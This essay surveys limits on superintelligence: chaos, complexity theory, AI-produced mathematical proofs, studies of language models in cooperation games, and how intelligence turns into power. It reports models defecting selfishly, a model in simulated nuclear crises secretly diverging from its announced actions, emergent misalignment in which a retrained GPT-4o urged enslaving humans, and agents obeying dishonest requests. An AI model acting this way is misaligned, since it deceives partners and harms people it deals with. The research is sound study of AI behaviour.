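They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict, though they call the question unsolved. If they are right, people would be harder to manipulate. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a kind of story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet. This sets off a chain of events that the AI had planned but no human could have followed. If errors grow from one conversation to the next as they do from disk to disk, no intelligence could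 plan such a chain.

### Steering instead of predicting

The AI in that story has an especially hard task because it acts once and then has to wait. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps where its path is predictable. Commenters on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the copy of his article on the forum LessWrong, replied that this undermines his conclusion about skill, because good players can keep a ball in play for days by avoiding the chaotic part of the table rather than predicting it.

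An agent can also control a chaotic system directly if it can intervene often enough. Suppose a player could measure the ball's path to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it back on course after every bounce. The error would grow to half a millimetre by the next disk, but she could correct it each time and continue forever. Her measurements would be a million times coarser than the ones that fail after 11 bounces. One commenter compared this to experimental fusion reactors, where fast but fairly simple control systems contain a chaotic plasma. He also listed ways to get a high score without playing well, such as opening the machine and changing the number.

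These replies refute the claim that chaos caps an agent's skill at everything it does. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that humans have achieved a great deal in the same chaotic world. To show that chaos would stop a superintelligence from doing much better, someone would have to show that humans have already found most of the world's regularities.

However, an agent that steers events by repeated correction needs sensors and motors, or cooperative people, in the right place the whole time. This gives others more opportunities to notice it and cut it off than they would have with an agent that could foresee everything, start a chain of events and leave.

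### Problems that stay hard with complete information

A delivery driver may know the exact distance between every two cities on a list and still be unable to find the shortest route through them all. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, the best methods that always work take roughly 2ⁿ steps for *n* cities, so each extra city doubles the work. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about 10 more cities in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and one a million times faster can handle about 20 more.

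A cleverer method might avoid the doubling, and whether one exists is closely tied to the most famous open question in computer science, whether P equals NP. Theorists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of problems that efficient methods can solve. NP is the class of problems for which an efficient method can check a proposed solution, as anyone can check a completed Sudoku. If P = NP, then every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently. The question was still publicly open in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ.

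Hardness would matter less if efficient methods could always get close to the best solution. Suppose a host wants to divide guests between two rooms to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2014) describes a method from the 1990s that is guaranteed to separate, on average, at least 87.856 percent as many pairs as the best division. If the best division separates 1,000 pairs, the method will separate at least 878 on average.

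If Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture is true, no efficient method can improve on this enough to guarantee 880 pairs out of 1,000 for every possible party unless P = NP. Aaronson noted in *Subhash Khot's prizewinning research* that the conjecture implies similar limits for dozens of other important problems, each with its own threshold, but that experts had no firm consensus on whether it was true.

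On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture by an internal AI model. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a certificate in Lean, a programming language in which computers can check proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, called the proof's central construction "some alien craziness" and could not read the paper without help from an AI. The proof means that, if P and NP differ, no superintelligence will ever find an efficient method that guarantees 880 pairs.

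The limit applies to methods that must succeed on every possible input, including the hardest ones. Real inputs are often much easier. In 2006 mathematicians found a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest possible, although no computer could ever carry out 2⁸⁵⁹⁰⁰ steps. Humans face the same worst cases as machines, so the Unique Games result is no reason to think that people are near the best achievable performance on the problems they care about.

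### Limits that people had only assumed

Much of what people believe about hard problems is unproved, and in October 2026 one important belief turned out to be false. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had proposed the exponential time hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must set *n* switches to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. The hypothesis is that every method for solving such puzzles needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. Researchers then derived the hardness of many other problems from it. OpenAI and Anthropic both released AI proofs that the hypothesis is false, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler proof followed within a month.

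The discovery doesn't make anyone better at solving actual puzzles. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version of OpenAI's new algorithm differs from trying every possibility only for puzzles with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and conditions, more than any computer could store. The discovery also doesn't help the delivery driver, because translating his problem into 3-SAT requires too many extra switches.

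A false assumption in encryption could have large, immediate effects. Most of the encryption that protects bank transfers and state secrets relies on mathematical problems that seem hard but that nobody has proved hard. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI* that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged an immediate move to newer methods after private warnings from AI companies. The agency said the companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems in use. Tangermann (2026) noted in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* that no company had publicly announced a way to break the current standards. Whatever the discoveries are, a secret protected by an unproved assumption is much less safe from a superintelligence than one protected by a random key used once.

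Experts have changed their estimates only a little. Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the refutation had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 percent to 95. He raised it to 96 in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP, algebraic relatives of P and NP, are different.

### Mathematics in 2026

Kelly's objection to thinkism is weakest in mathematics, where nobody has to wait for cells to grow and a computer can check a fully written-out proof. Mathematics is therefore the best subject for seeing how far thinking alone can go.

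On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. This suggests the AI did more than try possibilities faster than people can.

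OpenAI then used a version of its next model, Astra, to solve ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The company said the computing for each cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) remarked that it didn't say on how many other problems it had spent as much without finding a solution. Without that number, we can't tell how reliably the model solved such problems.

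The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was one of 372 results that OpenAI released in October. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 103 groups of these results in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and neighbouring fields. Some improved only very slightly on old records. For example, *n* log *n* had long seemed to be the limit on how fast two *n*-digit numbers could be multiplied, and the new method lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to something like 0.9999999999999. Other results contradicted what experts believed. Aaronson helped pose a question about quantum computers in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what he and most of his colleagues expected.

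On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for the prime numbers. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof also covers a more general version and runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Four days later OpenAI released a new algorithm for linear programming, the task of finding the best plan within given limits, such as the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm takes doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in the field, had called finding an efficient algorithm of this kind one of the two big open problems in optimization.

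Chollet's argument fits this case poorly. These problems had become harder in his sense, since generations of mathematicians had already tried the easier approaches, but AI models solved many of them within a few months. Greater intelligence, or at least far more thinking, overcame the growing difficulty.

That is weaker evidence about sciences that depend on observation. The Riemann hypothesis already followed from axioms that fit on a page, so the models needed no new facts about the world to prove it. As far as anyone knows, how a cell ages doesn't follow from anything people have written down. In the discussion about pinball, one commenter said that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may take a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. A superintelligent designer would save at most those two days, unless its vaccine also needed less testing or people trusted it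 sooner.

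## How AI models behave in cooperation games, 2025–2026

Many people would expect AI models that reason well enough to solve hard mathematical problems to be morally good too. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested for this expectation in nine studies with 3,895 people. In one study, British participants read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI, whose very low intelligence rose to a superhuman level after a breakthrough. Myers and Everett told them that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve goals, whatever those were. The participants still expected the agent to care more about fairness, helping others and avoiding harm after the breakthrough. Their ratings of this concern rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 points for the machine on a seven-point scale. Trust in the machine rose by about two points, while trust in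 Tom hardly changed.

People therefore linked intelligence with good motives more strongly in machines than in humans, although there is more reason to expect the link in humans, because they depend on each other. Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI systems currently match human moral judgements better, but attribute this mostly to the work companies put into training them. The ratings may also have risen partly because it is hard to imagine a machine of very low intelligence caring about fairness at all. In another of the studies, participants expected a cleverer AI to be more dangerous as well as more trustworthy.

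### Reasoning models in 2025

In late 2024 companies began releasing reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. If thinking harder made an agent kinder, these models should have cooperated more than earlier models.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found the opposite. Li and Shirado began with a public goods game, in which four players each decide whether to put their money into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. A player who puts in a dollar gets only 50 cents of it back, so a selfish player keeps the dollar, although all four would double their money if they all contributed. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, contributed in 96 of 100 single-round games. When Li and Shirado made it work through 15 steps before deciding, it contributed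 in 33.

They then compared reasoning models with similar models from the same developer that answer directly. The table shows how many games out of 100 each model cooperated in.

| Direct model → reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 (OpenAI) | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking (Google) | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 (DeepSeek) | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
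| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Each game lasted one round, so a player that cared only about its own payoff did best by defecting. The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google usually defected. But calculating the payoffs doesn't determine whether a player should care only about its own, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating when it reasoned. Claude also provides the table's fairest comparison of the effect of reasoning, because the same model can answer with or without extended thinking, whereas o1 differs from GPT-4o in other ways too.

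DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, even without reasoning. Yet it gave away 49 percent of its money, on average, in a game where one player decides how much to give another. It may have defected because it predicted that its partner would defect, rather than out of greed.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four models play the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its own points while receiving a share of what the others contributed. But GPT-4o then began to contribute less, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less. Li and Shirado didn't tell the models how many rounds they would play, only that future interactions were uncertain, which gave a selfish player little reason to contribute now so that others would contribute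 later.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a longer game with rewards and punishments. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, a copy had 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. It had another 20 tokens that it could keep or, if it had joined a group that allowed this, spend on rewarding and punishing others. If nobody rewarded or punished, each copy made 52 tokens in a round when everyone contributed everything and 40 when nobody contributed.

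The four models without special training in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed the least. It wrote in one round that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", and its groups eventually stopped contributing. These groups earned 39.8 tokens a round, slightly less than if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. GPT-4o earned the most, at 48.1.

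Contributing wasn't enough to make a group rich, however. The reasoning model o3-mini, on its highest setting, contributed 12.6 tokens on average, which would have left each player with about 47.5 if nobody had punished anyone. The players ended up with 37. Each punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the target, so they must have punished each other heavily. GPT-4o-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, also punished a lot, and it earned less than three of the five reasoning settings. Two of those five settings were run only once because the experiments were expensive.

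### Twenty-five models and 38 games

These experiments tested only a few models, and Claude's results suggested that reasoning might not be what mattered most. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) covers 826,990 decisions by 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. The games included auctions, bargaining, games that reward coordinated choices, and four versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

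Skill at competition and coordination was similar across the models. Coordination rates ranged from 62 to 85 percent, and scores on an index of competitiveness ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38. Cooperation rates varied far more, from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas. Knowing which company developed a model helped predict its cooperation more than knowing its size, reasoning ability or generation.

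Even so, cooperation could change a lot between one company's models.

| Models | Cooperation rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's small models: GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano | 50.3, 38.5, 15.1, 6.3, 1.5 |
| Google's Flash models: Gemini 2.0, 2.5, 3 | 8.3, 28.5, 56.8 |
| Anthropic's small models: two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.3, 39.8 |
| Anthropic's larger models: Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 69.0 to 71.5 |

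OpenAI's smallest models became less cooperative over the same period in which Google's models became more cooperative, although both companies' models were getting more capable. If greater capability consistently raised or lowered cooperation, the two trends should have matched. OpenAI's decline doesn't describe its models in general, because the much larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. The decline would still matter to a business that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini in a purchasing system, because the new model cooperated about an eighth as often.

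The large and small models in this comparison faced different opponents. Nine of the larger models played only against fixed programs, such as tit for tat, and only once in each combination. The other 16, mostly small, also played against each other. Many models copy their opponents, so their cooperation rates depend on whom they play. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8 percent of rounds after its opponent had cooperated, but in only 4.5 percent after a defection. At those rates, it would cooperate in about 71 percent of rounds against opponents that cooperate three-quarters of the time, but in about 31 percent against opponents that cooperate 30 percent of the time. Anthropic's larger models may therefore have cooperated more than its small ones partly because they met more cooperative opponents.

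The trends at OpenAI and Google don't have this problem, since all the models in those two rows faced the same kinds of opponents. Unfriendly opponents also can't explain GPT-5 Nano's behaviour, because it cooperated in only 2.1 percent of rounds right after its partner had cooperated.

Affonso suggests that all the models learned to compete and coordinate from the mathematics and logic in their training text, while each company's later training shaped how much they cooperate. This explanation fits the results and the idea that people can build similarly capable agents with different dispositions. But Affonso compared only finished models. To show that a particular kind of training was responsible, someone would have to train copies of the same model in different ways.

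### The last round

Affonso told the models that each game would last ten rounds. A selfish player defects in a round it knows is the last, so the tenth round is a better test of motives than the first nine. People cooperate about 10 to 20 percent of the time in a final round like this.

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and still cooperated 56 to 57 percent of the time in the tenth. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and stayed above 54 percent through the ninth, but never cooperated in the tenth. Its overall cooperation rate was therefore quite high, even though it behaved as a clever selfish player would.

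Claude mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in its written reasons even in the last round. Affonso takes this as a sign that cooperation is a final goal for these models, but admits that they may not have applied the argument about last rounds. Even if Affonso is right, their cooperation doesn't look like benevolence in the strict sense. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cares enough about her partner (*w* above 2/3) cooperates whatever the partner does, but Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated after a defection. It seems to have followed a rule of reciprocity, which is useful in a business partner but wouldn't protect someone who had wronged it, or who it mistakenly believed had.

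de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in games of 20 rounds. They programmed the partners, some of whom were generous while others cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating. They also told the models about each partner's reputation and showed them pictures of the partner's face after every round.

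Which developer made the model mattered much less here. The three models cooperated 57, 52 and 54 percent of the time, respectively, because all of them responded strongly to how their partner played. On average, they cooperated in 91 percent of rounds with generous partners and 18 percent with exploitative ones. The very wide range in Affonso's results is therefore due in large part to OpenAI's smallest models.

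The models still behaved differently in the last round. With generous partners, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, although the Gemini 3 models in Affonso's study never cooperated in the last round. The difference between the studies might come from the faces, the reputations or the request to explain each choice, but whatever the cause, Gemini's last-round behaviour isn't a fixed trait. de Melo and colleagues point out that anyone who knows which model is behind an agent can exploit it. For example, a partner who expects GPT-5.2 to defect in round 20 has a reason to defect in round 19.

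de Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for a player whatever the partner does. The three newer models always cooperated. Older ones (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) did so only about 60 percent of the time, often because they were trying to match a partner who had defected. A model that makes itself and its partner poorer in this way has misunderstood the game. So some of what looked like selfishness or kindness in older models was probably error, as with the low scorers in the Warwick experiments.

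The results also complicate the claim that reasoning makes models selfish. GPT-5.2, which reasons, cooperated 54 percent of the time in these games, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4o. The two models differ in much more than reasoning, but at least the large drop in cooperation that Li and Shirado measured wasn't permanent. GPT-4o cooperated far more in Li and Shirado's study, 95 percent of the time. The difference between studies was even larger for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cooperated 96 percent of the time in their single-round dilemmas and 8 percent in Affonso's games.

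### Long memories and large numbers

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested seven models whose weights anyone can download. Each model played four games against copies of itself for up to 500 rounds. Liu and colleagues varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. They set the chance of another round at 99 percent and told the models this. That chance is high enough for a selfish player to gain by cooperating with a partner who returns favours.

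A longer memory reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 percent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when shown the last two rounds and in 21 percent when shown the last 80. An occasional defection remained in the history for dozens of rounds, and the models kept reacting to it. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an invented one in which everyone had cooperated, cooperation largely recovered, so the length of the text wasn't the main cause of the decline. Cooperation often fell less when the models answered without first writing out their reasoning.

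In the other ten combinations, the models cooperated at least 95 percent of the time, however long the history was. Their written reasoning was more about future rounds and less about past ones. To test whether this mattered, Liu and colleagues gave a small model, Mistral-7B, further training on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With an 80-round memory, the model then cooperated more in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points, including the three not in the training examples. But 98 percent of the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned simply to cooperate rather than to think ahead. Either way, a little extra training changed how it treated its partners and left its scores on tests of general ability about the same.

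Models also react to details that should make no difference. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change a selfish player's best choice or the threshold for δ, which is a ratio of payoff differences. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied the payoffs by ten different numbers between 0.01 and 1,000 and had five models play 10,000 games. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied by 8 percentage points between the scales, GPT-5.4 Nano's by 24 and Grok 4.20's by 64, from 27 percent to 91. The models also differed in which scales produced the most cooperation and in how the language of the instructions affected their play.

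Han and colleagues also told some players "You are cooperative" and others "You are selfish". Grok and the Chinese model Qwen3 cooperated more when told they were selfish, at every scale. They couldn't establish why, but the game's story was about a police interrogation, so a model might have taken "cooperative" to mean helpful to the police. A cooperation rate measured with one set of payoffs and one wording may not hold even for the same game described differently.

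### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model announced what it would do and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, to represent accidents. Eight of the options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when losing badly.

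GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it knew a crisis had a deadline. In open-ended crises, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one game out of six, and its restraint lost it all four of its games against other models. When it knew the crisis would end after a set number of turns, it used these weapons in every game and won six out of eight against other models. In one game, it spent several turns taking milder action than it had announced, then struck near the deadline, after its opponent had learned to discount its threats. This resembles defecting in a known last round. However, Payne's crises with deadlines also had different storylines from the open-ended ones, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the change.

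In Payne's simulated crises, Claude usually kept its word when the stakes were low, and its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. Once a crisis turned nuclear, it mostly went further than it had announced. Affonso's Claude models often kept cooperating even when they had nothing to gain. They were mostly later versions, but the difference in situation probably matters more. A prisoner's dilemma rewards partners who help each other, whereas Payne's crises all ended with a winner and a loser. Because the simulation was nearly zero-sum, a model that played to win it did not necessarily mistake the world for a zero-sum game.

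Models were less aggressive in another test of the same kind of decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 situations, half of them crises. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers about crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose to threaten nuclear force more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers.

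Part of the gap arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a player with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them in about 28 percent of games. That is still far below the 64 to 86 percent Payne found. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's set-up, in which an opponent keeps escalating and somebody has to lose.

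The multiple-choice answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time to only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States in otherwise identical situations. This gap may partly reflect real differences in the two countries' policies. Restraint also varied by topic. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it advised against joining arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven did.

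### Conduct outside games

If training shapes how cooperative a model is, people should also be able to use it to worsen a model's conduct without making the model less capable. Affonso cites an experiment that did this by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with code that had security holes, without mentioning them. The retrained model then gave harmful advice and wrote that AI should enslave humans, in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It misbehaved in about a fifth of its answers to a set of questions chosen to reveal the problem.

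The training didn't have this effect when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a harmless reason, such as teaching a class on security, so the bad code alone wasn't responsible. The model seems to have learned something general about what sort of assistant it was. It didn't need better reasoning to become worse, and its existing intelligence didn't prevent the change.

It is less clear whether games can predict this sort of conduct. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar and colleagues, 2026), cited in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), links models' cooperative tendencies to how well they work in teams, which is a reason not to dismiss the games. But a model that works well in a team may not behave well when nobody is likely to notice, and in most of these games each player sees all of the other's past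 moves.

A model may also help one person at the expense of others. Affonso cites a study by Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents complied with 79 to 98 percent of requests to act dishonestly, compared with 42 percent for human agents. Attempts to correct this worked less well on newer models than on older ones. Such an agent could treat its partner in a game well and still cheat a stranger if its user asked.

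## How intelligence becomes power, and what holds it back, 2023–2026

How much an AI agent's motives matter depends on what it can do. People who think a superintelligence could do almost anything often compare us with chimpanzees. Clearer Thinking's *Why don't chimps run the world?* (2023) argues that although chimps are faster and stronger, humans run the world because they are better at thinking, learning and coordinating. If AI becomes better than us at all three, it warns, we may end up in the chimps' position.

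Yudkowsky used the comparison in his 2017 reply to Chollet. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on LessWrong, calls it "pretty compelling" but objects that it is a sample of one. Other pairs of species fit the argument less well. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than baboons, for example, but they don't control baboons, which are far more numerous and live across much more of Africa.

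In *Better without AI* (2023), David Chapman, a former AI researcher, questions whether humans owe their power to intelligence. He writes that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that gave them much more power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and the Industrial Revolution almost certainly didn't happen because people had become innately cleverer.

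Chapman puts the start too late. By about 13,000 years ago, people with stone tools had settled every continent except Antarctica and had probably helped wipe out many of the largest animals, which no chimpanzee could have done. But he is right about what came later. Human brains haven't grown in the past 10,000 years, while the world's population has risen from a few million to more than eight billion.

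Intelligence still mattered, because chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate technology and have accumulated very little. But Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that an AI wouldn't exceed us in the way that we exceed chimps. Humans have symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology, and chimps have essentially neither. An AI would have both too, but the step from having essentially neither to having both can't happen again.

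This is a good reason not to use the chimpanzee comparison to estimate the size of an AI's advantage. It is less reassuring about how quickly an AI could gain that advantage, because humans needed thousands of years to build up their knowledge, while an AI trained on human writing starts with much of it. But it doesn't start with the farms, factories and governments that people built along the way.

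### Authority and trust

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued on 16 May 2026 that people in the real world mostly get power by having the authority and trust to make many others work with them. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he heads as legitimate. Physicists, Patel says, "are not running the world." He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us about power because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning. He doesn't deny that an AI could seek power, but he doubts that training it to be very good at tasks such as coding gives it much of what makes a politician powerful.

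One reader replied by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reader is right that Patel's examples don't rule out that intelligence helps a lot in gaining power. Presidents also need charisma, ambition and a tolerance for risk, so the most intelligent candidate often loses. If several traits matter, the person at the top will rarely be the best at any one of them.

The same reader accepted that groups matter more than individuals but thought this made AI more worrying, because one AI is already a group. It can copy itself, pass on its memories and share what it has learned by sharing its weights, the numbers that store a model's training. A hospital that needs a thousand surgeons has to find them and train each one for years, while a company with one competent AI model needs only more computers to run more copies. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader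 of Patel's post added that human groups have to bring together people with different talents, whereas one AI might combine a physicist's understanding of nature with a politician's understanding of people, and then run in thousands of copies.

Copying gives AI an advantage in coordination that language never gave humans, which weakens Vinding's claim that the big step can't happen again. But a thousand copies of an adviser have no more authority than one, and they still depend on the people who control the money and the army to take their advice. Copies also share their faults, so someone who finds a way to deceive one can probably deceive them all.

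Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. Those firms would still have a great deal of power, because they could use their earnings to pay people to cooperate, even people who don't trust them.

### The appeal to national IQ

Patel cites Garett Jones, the economist who compared cooperation at American universities, to show that groups matter. Patel writes that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, but a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well the country does, because smarter societies cooperate and save more. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

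The claim about countries is contested, partly because the data are poor. The best-known collection of national IQ averages, by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, relies on small or unrepresentative samples for many countries and fills gaps with figures from neighbouring ones. Lynn and Vanhanen put the average IQ for sub-Saharan Africa below 70. The psychologist Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2010) reviewed the studies systematically and got about 82. They called for more research into whether Western tests measure the same thing there. Because the estimate changes by more than ten points depending on which studies are included, it can't support precise comparisons.

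Even with perfect data, it would be unclear whether higher scores make countries richer or wealth raises scores. Rich countries have better schools, food and medical care, all of which raise test scores. In many countries, average scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain. If scores had also been lower before the first tests, Trevithick's contemporaries would have done badly on a modern test by today's standards, yet they industrialized first. Patel's point about groups doesn't depend on the IQ figures. Trevithick's engine made Britain more powerful because Britain had mine owners to buy it, mechanics to improve it and banks to lend money.

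### How clever are the people at the top?

Researchers can compare intelligence and success directly within a single country. In Sweden, they can link tax and company records to the intelligence tests that the army gave nearly all young men for decades.

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared cognitive ability with wages for about 59,000 men. The two were strongly linked overall, but above roughly €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. That is equivalent to an IQ of about 115, which one person in six exceeds. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income.

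Top earners can be bright but not exceptional on average even when ability and income are fairly strongly linked. If both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.4, the top 1 percent of earners would average 1.07 standard deviations above the mean in ability, and the next 4 percent about 0.76. But a steady link also predicts that average ability keeps rising with income all the way up, so it can't explain the plateau. Luck, family connections and early success that leads to more success may count for more among the highest earners. Some of the cleverest men also choose research or medicine over better-paid work.

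Chief executives have more direct control over other people than most high earners do. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used data on more than a million Swedish men. The median head of a large company was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability, about the same level as doctors. The company heads were about half a standard deviation above doctors in both height and a psychologist's rating of qualities such as persistence and emotional stability. For every head of a large company, more than a hundred other managers had a better combination of all three traits.

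Patel guessed that extreme power might be more closely related to height than to skill with abstract concepts. The comparison with doctors fits his guess, but the one with everyone else shows that intelligence helps too. Elected office seems to follow a similar pattern. Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues found in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017) that Swedish politicians scored higher on intelligence tests than the people they represented, even after accounting for family background.

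These results suggest that high ability gets people into the group from which leaders come, but has much less effect on which of them become leaders. They don't show what would happen far outside the human range. The Swedish test, like the Finnish one, had only nine grades and couldn't identify exceptional minds. The men also competed against people about as clever as themselves. A superintelligence would not face such evenly matched competitors, although it would still need somebody to give it a job, a budget or a vote.

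### Five things that limit the value of intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed thinking about such limits in terms of the marginal return to intelligence, or how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. The marginal return to pilots, for example, is low in an air force that is short of planes, because hiring more pilots helps little. He considered millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human, and listed five factors that would still hold them back.

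| Limiting factor | Example | What more intelligence could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on animals take months | Find ways to learn the same things from cells in a dish |
| Need for data | Physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them | Get a bigger particle accelerator built sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems | Predict them only slightly further ahead |
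| Constraints from humans | Rules for clinical trials, people's habits | Improve the rules or make some trials unnecessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

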